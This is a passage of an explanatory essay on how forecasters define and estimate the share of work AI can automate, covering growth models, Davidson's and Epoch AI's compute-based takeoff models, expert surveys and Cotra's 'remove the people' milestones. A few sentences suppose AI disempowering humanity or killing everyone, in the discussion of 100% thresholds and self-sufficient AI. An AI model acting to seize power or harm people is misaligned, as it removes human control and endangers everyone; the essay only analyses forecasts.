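Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. The median answers imply that AI will perform about 18% of tasks in 2030, more than in the substantial scenario. But respondents expected AI to do only about half of that work alone, compared with three-quarters in the scenario. Their answers produced economic results broadly similar to the scenario's.

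These scenarios are useful for comparing assumptions, but they are probably too cautious about the long run. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and any effect of research on AI's own abilities, and they say their estimates of AI's effect on innovation are likely a lower bound. Charles Jones co-wrote both this work and Jones and Tonetti. According to a note in the Chinese translation of one of his essays, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he became an Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026.

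### Why the last few percent can matter most

Because of weak links, automating the first half of the work raises output less than automating the last few percent. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how output changes if AI does a given share of the work in unlimited amounts and workers stay on their current tasks.

| Share of work, by value | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
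| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, raising the automated share from 95% to 99% doubles output, as does raising it from zero to 80%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have removed the vast majority of such weak links.

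Growth after automation differs even more than the level of output. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, output eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that might stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Moving everyone into such jobs would raise output further, by up to 20 times in an economy where labour is the only input, but it would not change the long-run growth rate.

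At 100% automation, machines can produce more machines without human labor. The economy invests part of its output in new machines, which produce more output to invest, and growth accelerates as the machines improve. This assumes that nothing else becomes scarce. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists land-like physical inputs and services that customers want a person to provide among the things that could still hold growth back.

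### How quickly the gains could arrive

A growing automation share doesn't raise output by itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. Output rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

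Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions of the future in which automation speeds up research as well as production. More research leads to better machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks.

In the first case, machines keep improving at the rate they have across US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do 97% or 100% of tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because the economy is still far from either.

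In the second version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer usefully describes the economy. This version is better treated as an extreme case than a forecast because its growth rate starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

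These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, and the details have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier result that output would be 4% higher by 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November 2026, so the numbers may have changed again.

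The slow version is also less certain than its smooth path suggests. Its long-run growth rate depends on $\Phi$, a measure of how strongly automation and research reinforce each other:

$$\text{long-run growth} = \frac{\Phi \times \text{population growth}}{1-\Phi}$$

Jones and Tonetti estimate $\Phi$ at 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get there. If $\Phi$ were 0.9, the rate would be 9%, and if it were one or more, growth would accelerate without limit. The estimate depends on how fast machines have taken over tasks since 1950. If the true rate of automation were half the rate they got from their AI research tool, $\Phi$ would be about 0.57 by their approximate formula, and long-run growth would be 1.3% a year.

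Some critics expect faster automation, and others slower. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because AI will automate tasks earlier than Jones assumes. Moll and Imas think it is more reasonable to expect 4% to 5% a year for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly, but doubt that firms across the economy will automate as quickly.

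Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how much richer people will be before converting that into a growth rate. By Davidson's lower bound, automating half of all tasks doubles output. Growth then averages 4.7% a year if the doubling takes 15 years and 26% if it takes three.

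## Automation shares in forecasts based on computing power

Forecasts based on computing power estimate the automation share itself, whereas growth models take the share as given and work out its effect on output. These forecasts assume that AI trained with more computing power can do more tasks. They estimate what share of tasks AI can do at each level of training computing power, and how quickly AI companies will reach those levels.

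Computing power here means effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles. The numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Four orders of magnitude is a 10,000-fold increase.

### How Davidson's model works

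Davidson's 2023 model depends on two points on this curve. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² operations, and training AI able to do all of them would take 10³⁶. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴. The figure for 100% is based on an earlier estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI with the human brain and with evolution. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson multiplied her estimate by ten because she was forecasting AI that transforms the economy, and he thought AI that can do every cognitive task would be harder to build.

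A formula in the model's code calculates the rest of the curve. With the best-guess values, AI can do no tasks below 10³⁰ operations, 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10³⁰, and 50% at about 5 × 10³³.

The model then repeats four steps:

1. Multiply spending on the largest training run by the calculations each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms, which gives effective compute.
2. Read the share of tasks AI can do off the curve, and check that there is enough computing power to replace the people doing them.
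3. Raise economic output, and speed up research on chips and algorithms, to reflect the tasks AI has taken over.
4. Use the higher output to pay for a larger training run, with better chips and algorithms, and return to the first step.

In the model, AI research tasks have a separate automation curve and are slightly easier to automate than cognitive tasks in the economy as a whole. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, which is the defined start of takeoff, it might already have automated 40% of those in AI research, so AI would be speeding up its own development well before takeoff begins.

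In Davidson's model, investment jumps once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point he calls "wake up". Before that, the people and equipment devoted to chip research grow by about 4% a year, and afterwards by 17%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also starts to triple every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based the 17% on past growth in chip research and other fields, including US defence and space research after the Second World War. He admits that the model doesn't explain why investors would act this way, and the 6% is a guess about when they would notice.

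### What the model predicted in 2023

The simplest version leaves out any help from AI. Effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, it takes eight years to cross the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation.

A more detailed version that still left out AI's ability to speed up research and output gave 12 years, because it included more bottlenecks. Adding that ability cut the time to five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median fell to just under three years. The time was less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median date for full automation was 2043.

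His own forecast also had a median of three years but a wider range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He gave more weight than there was in the simulations to both a sudden jump in AI's abilities and ordinary delays in gathering data and putting AI to use.

These forecasts date from 2023, and Davidson acknowledged at the time that his estimate for full automation was higher than some others. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date moved to 2033. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers try other values.

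### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI later built its own model around the same kind of curve. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f(C) = \begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C \le T/10^{\Delta} \\[4pt] f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10} C - \log_{10}(T/10^{\Delta})}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta} < C \le T \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C > T \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is effective compute, including a bonus for letting AI think longer, and $f_0$ is the share of tasks already automated, set at 10%. $T$ is the effective compute needed for full automation, about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. $\Delta$ is the number of orders of magnitude over which the share rises from 10% to 100%. It is about six by default, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. The table compares this curve with Davidson's.

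| Share of tasks AI can do | Davidson | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | Already reached |
| 20% | 1 × 10³² | 1.5 × 10³¹ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 1.5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 1 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Davidson measures effective compute in terms of 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI in terms of 2025 algorithms, so the gaps between rows are easier to compare than the numbers themselves. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute on Davidson's curve and just over five on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI took its figure for full automation from Cotra's research, which used 2020 algorithms, and apparently did not convert it to 2025 algorithms. If so, its curve overstates the compute needed for full automation.

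Instead of a 6% trigger, *GATE* has an imaginary planner who knows the curve and chooses how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over time. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain by giving it several possible curves, which are identical up to some point, after which all but one level off before 100%. The planner finds out which curve is right only as AI improves. This represents the real problem fairly well, since evidence from the early part of a curve can't show whether the last tasks will follow the same pattern.

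The model can be run with either of two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, they move at once to tasks that AI can't yet do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one kind of task and leaves the labour force for good when AI takes it over. In the earlier example, where AI does a third of the work in unlimited amounts, the combined output of all tasks would grow 2.8-fold under the first assumption and 1.9-fold under the second, at the model's default elasticity of about 0.6. Epoch AI says the choice typically has only a modest effect on the path of growth. That makes sense in a model that always ends in full automation, because the tasks left to people limit output only temporarily.

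Epoch AI acknowledges that its model uses a fixed list of tasks that differ only in complexity. The model doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual work. Economic incentives can speed up or delay the automation of a task, but they can't change the order in which tasks are automated. For example, a rise in plumbers' wages couldn't cause plumbing to be automated before accounting.

### What supports the shape of the curve

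Nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks AI can do at different levels of computing power, so forecasters have to judge the gap in computing power between 20% and 100% from indirect evidence. In Davidson's analysis, this gap was the second most important input for takeoff speed, after the effective compute needed for full automation.

The *Takeoff speeds report* goes through the evidence and gives each piece a weight from one to five. Some of it suggests a wide gap:

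- **Language models.** GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which is about five orders of magnitude.
- **Benchmarks.** Extrapolating the scores of language models suggested they would master the easiest of a set of tests about four orders of magnitude before the hardest. Real work varies more than these tests do.
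- **Kinds of training.** AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took 10,000 times as much computing power to train. If some jobs need AI trained in the more expensive way, the gap could be very wide.

Other evidence suggests a narrow gap. Studies of people link a 10% larger brain to about 4.5 more IQ points. Davidson extends this to a brain ten times as large, which gives about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training an AI model ten times as large takes about 100 times the computing power, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. In the board game Go, AI needed only one to three orders of magnitude to go from the level of an intermediate amateur to that of the world's best player.

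The brain comparison is the weakest of these. It extrapolates a small correlation among people far beyond the range observed in the studies, and it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. Go is a single game, so it provides little evidence about how far apart different kinds of work are.

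A better argument for a narrow gap is that partly automating a job is difficult. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and firms can't fit AI into a job until it can do 80 of the 90. AI could then learn to do most of the basic tasks with almost no effect on the economy, and soon afterwards take over nearly every job at about the same time. This difficulty depends more on how firms organise work than on AI, and it affects the curve only because Davidson counts a task when firms could readily adapt to the AI.

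Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude but thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Epoch AI, which had little more evidence, assumed that AI would begin to automate noticeably more work after another decade of growth in computing power, and converted that decade into five orders of magnitude. It describes its evidence as weak and allows a gap of about four to nine orders of magnitude. It based its assumption partly on Davidson's forecast, so the rough agreement between the two curves is not independent support for either.

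The next table shows how long the takeoff lasts if the gap is two, four or eight orders of magnitude. The middle column uses Davidson's simple method without help from AI. The first order of magnitude takes almost no time, because companies can use more of the world's chips for the largest training run, and the rest go by at 0.4 a year. The last column uses 1.3 a year, the median speed with AI's help in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

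| Gap | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 17.5 years | 6 years |

The full range is wider because the speed of progress is also uncertain. In the slides, a gap of one order of magnitude with fast progress gives a takeoff of six months, while a gap of eight orders of magnitude with slow progress gives a takeoff of 16 years. A forecast of three years therefore depends mostly on the guess about the gap, and the economic model can't make that guess more reliable.

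### Objections to Davidson's curve

A detailed critique of the model, published online, concentrates on the part of the curve below 20%. The code sets these points from the size of the gap above 20%, so changing the estimate for the hardest tasks also changes the estimates for the easiest ones. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the estimate for 20% alone, the compute needed for 6% automation falls by a factor of about ten. The investment boom then arrives about two and a half years sooner, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks.

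The critic tried a different curve, which kept the early points fixed when the later ones moved, and takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson, who commented on a draft, replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't justify such an exact link. His full report also seems inconsistent with the code. According to the critique, he expected the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code makes it about half as wide.

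The critique also disputes one of the model's best-known results. Davidson finds that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because a wider gap means AI reaches 20% earlier and has longer to help with research. But in reality, whatever slows the takeoff may also make AI less helpful. If AI struggles to fit into complicated workflows, it will struggle in research laboratories too. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the bottlenecks in research and removed the option of compensating for weaker training with more thinking time, full automation came later. Davidson's result holds in the model when only the gap changes, but it is not a safe rule for forecasting.

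New tasks are a problem for both models. Davidson suggests working around this by assuming stronger bottlenecks and accounting for any new tasks when estimating the compute needed for full automation. But the number of new tasks depends on how long full automation takes, which the model is supposed to predict.

### Where the world stands on the curve

In 2023, Davidson used estimates of AI revenue to argue that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that automated 1% of their work would add about $500 billion to the economy. Estimates of the AI market were between $10 billion and $100 billion, or 0.02% to 0.2% of those earnings. He noted that AI might add more to the economy than its market size, and that he didn't know how reliable the market estimates were.

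By the same reasoning, every $50 billion in annual AI revenue adds 0.1 percentage points to the share. If all AI companies together earned $250 billion in 2026, the share would be 0.5%. Annual revenue would have to reach $10 trillion for the share to reach 20%. Market estimates in 2022 suggested that the value AI adds was doubling about every two years. At that pace, growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion would take 13 years.

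But revenue is a poor guide to what AI could readily automate. It reflects what customers use AI for and, like the adjusted measure discussed earlier, can fall as AI gets cheaper. If AI did work worth $500 billion in wages and customers paid a tenth of that, the revenue method would put the share at 0.1% instead of 1%.

Epoch AI's *GATE* also starts from spending but reaches a much higher share. Spending on computing had risen to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. In Epoch AI's model, automated tasks become cheap and lose their share of income, so this spending implies that computers had automated about 10% of tasks. Davidson's method would turn the same 0.1% of output, about $100 billion, into 0.2% of tasks. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counts every task computers have taken over, not just those automated by recent AI. The rest comes from the assumed elasticity and the cost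 of running AI, so neither figure is a measurement.

The low estimate for 2023 also affected Davidson's forecast. He discarded and redrew any simulation in which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which made the predicted takeoff faster. If AI could do 3% of tasks in 2023, he discarded some of the simulations closest to the truth.

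Davidson's curve gives another way to estimate the share. According to the slides, effective compute in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year. From 3 × 10²⁴ in 2022, that pace would bring it to about 3 × 10²⁸ in 2026. Davidson's best-guess curve stays at zero until 10³⁰, which implies that AI still can't readily automate any of these tasks. That is hard to believe when so many people hand programming and office work to AI, and it suggests that his best guess for the compute required was much too high.

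Investment also grew before AI reached the 6% trigger, which by the revenue method would mean $3 trillion a year. Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars when he wrote, while Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but the increase is large. AI may already have been able to do far more than its revenue suggested, but investors were probably responding at least partly to what they expected it to do later. A trigger based on the current share leaves out those expectations.

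### Why later models use named milestones

A later review posted with Davidson's summary of his model, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". But some forecasters have stopped using percentages. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, bases its later models on named milestones such as an automated coder, which is roughly AI that can do all the programming in an AI company's research.

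The main attraction of a coding milestone is probably that people could tell when AI had reached it. An AI company can check whether it still needs programmers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson warns that measures such as the share of tasks risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality", and nobody can check whether AI has just passed 20% of the world's cognitive tasks. A coding milestone also concerns the work that matters most for the feedback loop. AI that took over all tax preparation would raise the automation share but do almost nothing to speed up AI research.

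Defining a named milestone, such as an automated coder, involves many of the same choices as defining an automation share. An automated coder can do 100% of the tasks on a very short list, and whoever defines the milestone has to decide whether that list includes reviewing code, choosing what to build and fixing failures at night. We can also infer little from the milestone about the rest of the economy, since AI could write all of a company's software and still be unable to run a care home or negotiate a contract.

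To predict how much an automated coder would speed up AI research, a forecaster still has to know what fraction of that research is coding. By Davidson's formulas, research would go 1.25 to 2 times as fast if coding is 20% of the work, and 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast if it is 40%.

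## Choosing the percentage, and the test of removing the people

Most forecasters who use an automation share pick a round number with little explanation. Davidson calls his 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary", but he explains why he didn't go much lower or higher. AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, that would reveal little about its progress at other work. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so a forecast that started there would miss much of the takeoff.

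These are good reasons to avoid 5% and 50%, but they would support 15% or 30% just as well as 20%. The argument against 5% also assumes a weighted share, because driving provides millions of jobs but is only a few entries in a plain count of tasks and could never reach 5% of them.

Milestones set at "most" tasks have a weaker justification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and note that researchers have no agreed threshold. A threshold of half is easy to explain, but nothing in particular changes when the share goes from 49% to 51%.

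The strongest argument is for choosing 100%, because output then no longer depends on people, which is why growth models behave so differently at that point. Davidson adds that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently. But a single task that is hard to automate can delay a 100% milestone indefinitely. This may be partly why the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the automation of every occupation as late as 2116.

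Thresholds of 90% and 99% are convenient compromises that avoid that problem by leaving out the hardest tasks. How much this matters depends on which tasks remain. With a 90% threshold, they could be ceremonial work that few people would miss, or they could include repairing the power grid.

"Virtually all" is vaguer still. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that is at least as good as top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of the project's blog called this useless without a number, because 99% could be much harder than 98%, just as a spaceship needs ever more energy to get closer to the speed of light. On O*NET's list of about 18,800 tasks, 98% would leave people with about 380 tasks and 99% with about 190. Unlike with the spaceship, no law of physics makes the last few percent of tasks the hardest. The objection is still fair, because readers can't tell from "virtually"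 whether AI has to be able to do those 190 tasks.

### How the threshold changed the dates in 2018

The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. They received 203 responses, 164 of them complete, from people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected this to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The table shows the median forecast of the number of years until AI systems could collectively do a given share of tasks.

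| Share of tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 99% | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |

Going from 50% to 90% of tasks added 15 years to the middle forecast, and going from 90% to 99% added another 25. Respondents evidently expected the last tasks to take by far the longest to automate. Forecasts based on computing power often don't assume this. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, the share rises as steadily at the end as at the start, so going from 90% to 99% takes only 0.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or little more than a year at Davidson's average pace without help from AI.

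Respondents also disagreed more about higher thresholds. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer that the researchers interpreted as "never". All 15 did so for 99% of tasks, but only five did for 50%. People at a conference on human-level AI expected AI to reach the 90% and 99% thresholds in roughly half the time others expected. For the 50% threshold, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

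Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about a single broadly capable system rather than many specialised ones. This raised the median forecast for 90% of tasks from 25 years to 32.5, but left the forecast for 99% at 50 years. They didn't ask when such a system could do half of all tasks, because they couldn't imagine a broadly capable system that could do only half. That now seems to have been a mistake, since a single chatbot can do part of the work in a great many jobs.

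Nobody can properly grade the prediction of 40% by 2023 because, as Epoch AI points out, the survey didn't define "automatable". The 2023 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues put the share at 15% if only a language model counts and 47% if added software counts too, so the prediction was either far too high or slightly too low. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves saw "minimal value for quantitative forecasting" in the survey answers because they ranged so widely.

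### Percentages in recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition of AGI also uses a threshold of 90%. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

The respondents in 2018 put 90% of tasks at about 2043, seven years earlier than the 2026 experts did. Both definitions use 90%, but most of the difficulty comes from their other requirements. The newer definition requires AI to outperform a worker at the 90th percentile, while the older one required only the level of a typical human. The newer one also applies the 90% to each occupation separately. The later date therefore doesn't mean that experts became more pessimistic.

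Other questions fix the date and ask for the percentage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the same panel expected AI to assist in 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% by 2030. The prediction market Manifold gives the wording in its question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, which asks what percentage of work hours the St. Louis Fed's study, or a similar one, will estimate as "assisted by generative AI".

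This question is much easier to grade because it specifies which study will supply the answer. But it measures AI assistance, which is far weaker than automation. AI could assist in 100% of work hours while everyone kept their job and still did every task, with a little help.

FutureSearch tracks several researchers' forecasts of when "most purely cognitive labor" will be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than people can offer. It chose this wording to capture what the researchers' own, similar definitions have in common. The wording works well for tracking how one person's forecast changes over time, but it is riskier for comparing different people's forecasts. If one researcher takes "most" to mean 60% of cognitive work and another takes it to mean 95%, their forecasts could differ even if they expect the same progress in AI.

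### Asking what happens if the people leave

Ajeya Cotra faced the same difficulty when she defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she called that figure "pretty arbitrary" and warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time to a milestone that seems only a few years away.

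She proposed three milestones that depend less on an arbitrary number. They compare a sector's current output, $Y$, with its output if all the people left, $Y_{\text{machines}}$, and its output if all the machines went instead, $Y_{\text{people}}$:

$$\text{loss without people} = 1-\frac{Y_{\text{machines}}}{Y} \qquad \text{loss without machines} = 1-\frac{Y_{\text{people}}}{Y}$$

| Milestone | Reached when |
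|---|---|
| Adequacy | The loss without people first falls below 100% |
| Parity | The loss without people is smaller than the loss without machines |
| Supremacy | The loss without people is negative, so output would rise if they left |

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Machines have taken over most of the labour, but if people were barred from farm work, the tractors would stand idle and the harvest would be zero, as it would have been in the year 1000. Chess has reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move, so the way to win the most games on a given budget is to leave the person out.

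The advantage of these milestones is that each marks a real change. At adequacy, machines can keep a sector going without people, and at supremacy, having people involved does more harm than good. Parity is a more ordinary comparison, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a percentage.

Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy when she wrote. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the researchers, they would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years, and that supremacy would take just one more because parity would give AI companies the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands.

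### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

Machines can contribute to a sector's output even if the sector would lose 100% of that output without people. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. The two losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines are complements. Most of the harvest needs both a driver and a combine, so removing either one would eliminate it.

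The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines add up to exactly 100% if the two work separately. In a warehouse where machines pack 95 boxes an hour and people pack five, removing the people cuts output by 5% and removing the machines cuts it by 95%. The total can also be lower. If a guard and an alarm can each prevent every theft, removing just one of them leads to no thefts.

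The AI Futures Project's automated coder is in practice a parity test, defined as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group forecasts it partly from uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in mid-2026 that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

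By these numbers, parity can also be a weak milestone. At an uplift of 20, a company that gave up AI would code at a twentieth of its usual speed, a loss of 95%. At parity, losing the engineers would be about equally bad, so the AI alone would also code at about a twentieth of the usual speed. Cotra describes her 25% cut-off as "somewhat better than parity", but a company that loses 25% of its output still produces 15 times as much as one that loses 95%. The comparison is rough, because her cut-off applies to all of a company's research and the uplift only to coding.

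The choice of threshold matters less here than it did in the 2018 survey. The group's full model sets the threshold for an automated coder at an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which would add less than four months to the simple forecast. A quantity that keeps doubling passes high thresholds quickly, whereas a share of tasks can grow very slowly as it approaches 100%. This advantage lasts only if the doubling continues. Brendan, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

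### A sector where AI does 95% of the tasks

An insurance claims industry might have 100 equally important tasks, with AI doing 95 and people doing the other five, such as inspecting damaged buildings. The industry would have passed a milestone set at 20%, "most" or 90%, but not one set at 99% or 100%.

The removal test can give almost any result, depending on how well AI would do the five human tasks. The table assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and that AI keeps doing its other 95 tasks as before. If AI were removed rather than the people, the staff would have to divide their time among 100 tasks instead of five, and output would fall by about 95%.

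| How much of the five tasks AI could do, compared with people | Loss without people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| A thousandth as much | 98% | Adequacy |
| A tenth as much | 31% | Parity |
| As much | 0% | Parity |
| As much, and working with people currently costs 10% of output | Gain of 11% | Supremacy |

The share of tasks AI does is 95% in every row. It describes well how far the work has moved from people to machines, but it doesn't show whether the industry could survive without people. The removal test does show that, though predicting its result requires the same uncertain elasticity as the growth models. In the row where AI could do a tenth as much, an elasticity of 0.3 raises the loss from 31% to 65%.

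### Choices that the removal test doesn't avoid

The test of removing the people avoids several problems with automation shares. Nobody has to list or weight the tasks, and splitting one task into five doesn't change the result. But the test requires other choices.

One question is how long to wait after removing the people. An automated power station might run for a day without staff but fail within a month. Another is whether AI may take over the jobs they leave. Cotra allows this when she imagines teams of agents replacing the researchers. If AI could only continue the work it was already doing, a sector could fail the test because of how firms had used AI, even if AI was capable of doing all the work.

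The boundary of the sector also matters, because a farm without farmers still depends on people who refine diesel and repair tractors. In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra removed this ambiguity by applying the test to everyone. She calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans died. AI systems would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots to do all this. She chose this milestone because AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

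In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it might never exist. They clearly disagree about what will happen rather than about which percentage to use. But Cotra also expects a period when a few people still work in scattered parts of the supply chain and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

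A more serious weakness is that nobody runs the test. No company would hand its research over to AI that could barely keep it going, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly complained that the definition of the automated coder relies on "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would probably fall behind and go out of business, so even running the experiment might not show which loss was worse. In reply, the group acknowledged these weaknesses but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

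Another commenter suggested watching for the point at which a company spends as much on AI as on its engineers' salaries. This milestone would be easy to check, but it depends on the price of AI as well as its usefulness. If AI became ten times cheaper, a company could rely on it more than ever and spend less. A small version of the removal test might be more informative. For example, a company could give AI agents one real project and keep people away from it for a month, though success wouldn't prove that AI could run the whole company.

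Even a perfect removal test would reveal little about partial automation, because removing people would stop all output until machines could do at least some of every essential task. American farming would have lost all its output without people in both 1900, when it employed 38% of the workforce, and 2000, when it employed 2.4%.

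## Estimating the share by testing AI on occupational work

Nobody can remove all the people from an economy to see what AI would do without them, but researchers can give AI a sample of real work and count how much of it passes. Turning that count into an automation share takes four steps, each of which relies on an assumption:

1. Choose tasks from a range of occupations. The sample has to resemble the rest of the work in those occupations.
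2. Have AI do the tasks. Its instructions, files and tools have to resemble what a worker would have.
3. Grade the results. The graders have to accept and reject the same work that an employer would.
4. Scale up the pass rate with weights such as wages. The pass rate has to hold for all the work that the weights cover.

### From a pass rate to a share of wages

If $p_g$ is the pass rate on tasks sampled from a group of occupations $g$, and $W_g$ is the pay for all the work that the sample represents, the estimate is

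$$\text{automation share} \approx \frac{\sum_g W_g\,p_g}{\text{total wage bill}}$$

Suppose AI passes 70% of the sampled tasks, and the sample represents work that accounts for 40% of the wage bill. The test then supports a share of at most 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. It provides no evidence about the other 60% of the wage bill, which might include the wages of nurses and plumbers. AI may be able to do some of that work too, but showing that would require another test.

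The 28% doesn't yet account for reliability. A pass rate of 70% could mean that AI always succeeds at 70% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds at every task 70% of the time. In the second case, AI could do no task reliably enough for an employer who needs a 95% success rate, so the share would be zero. Testing AI once on each task can't distinguish between the two cases.

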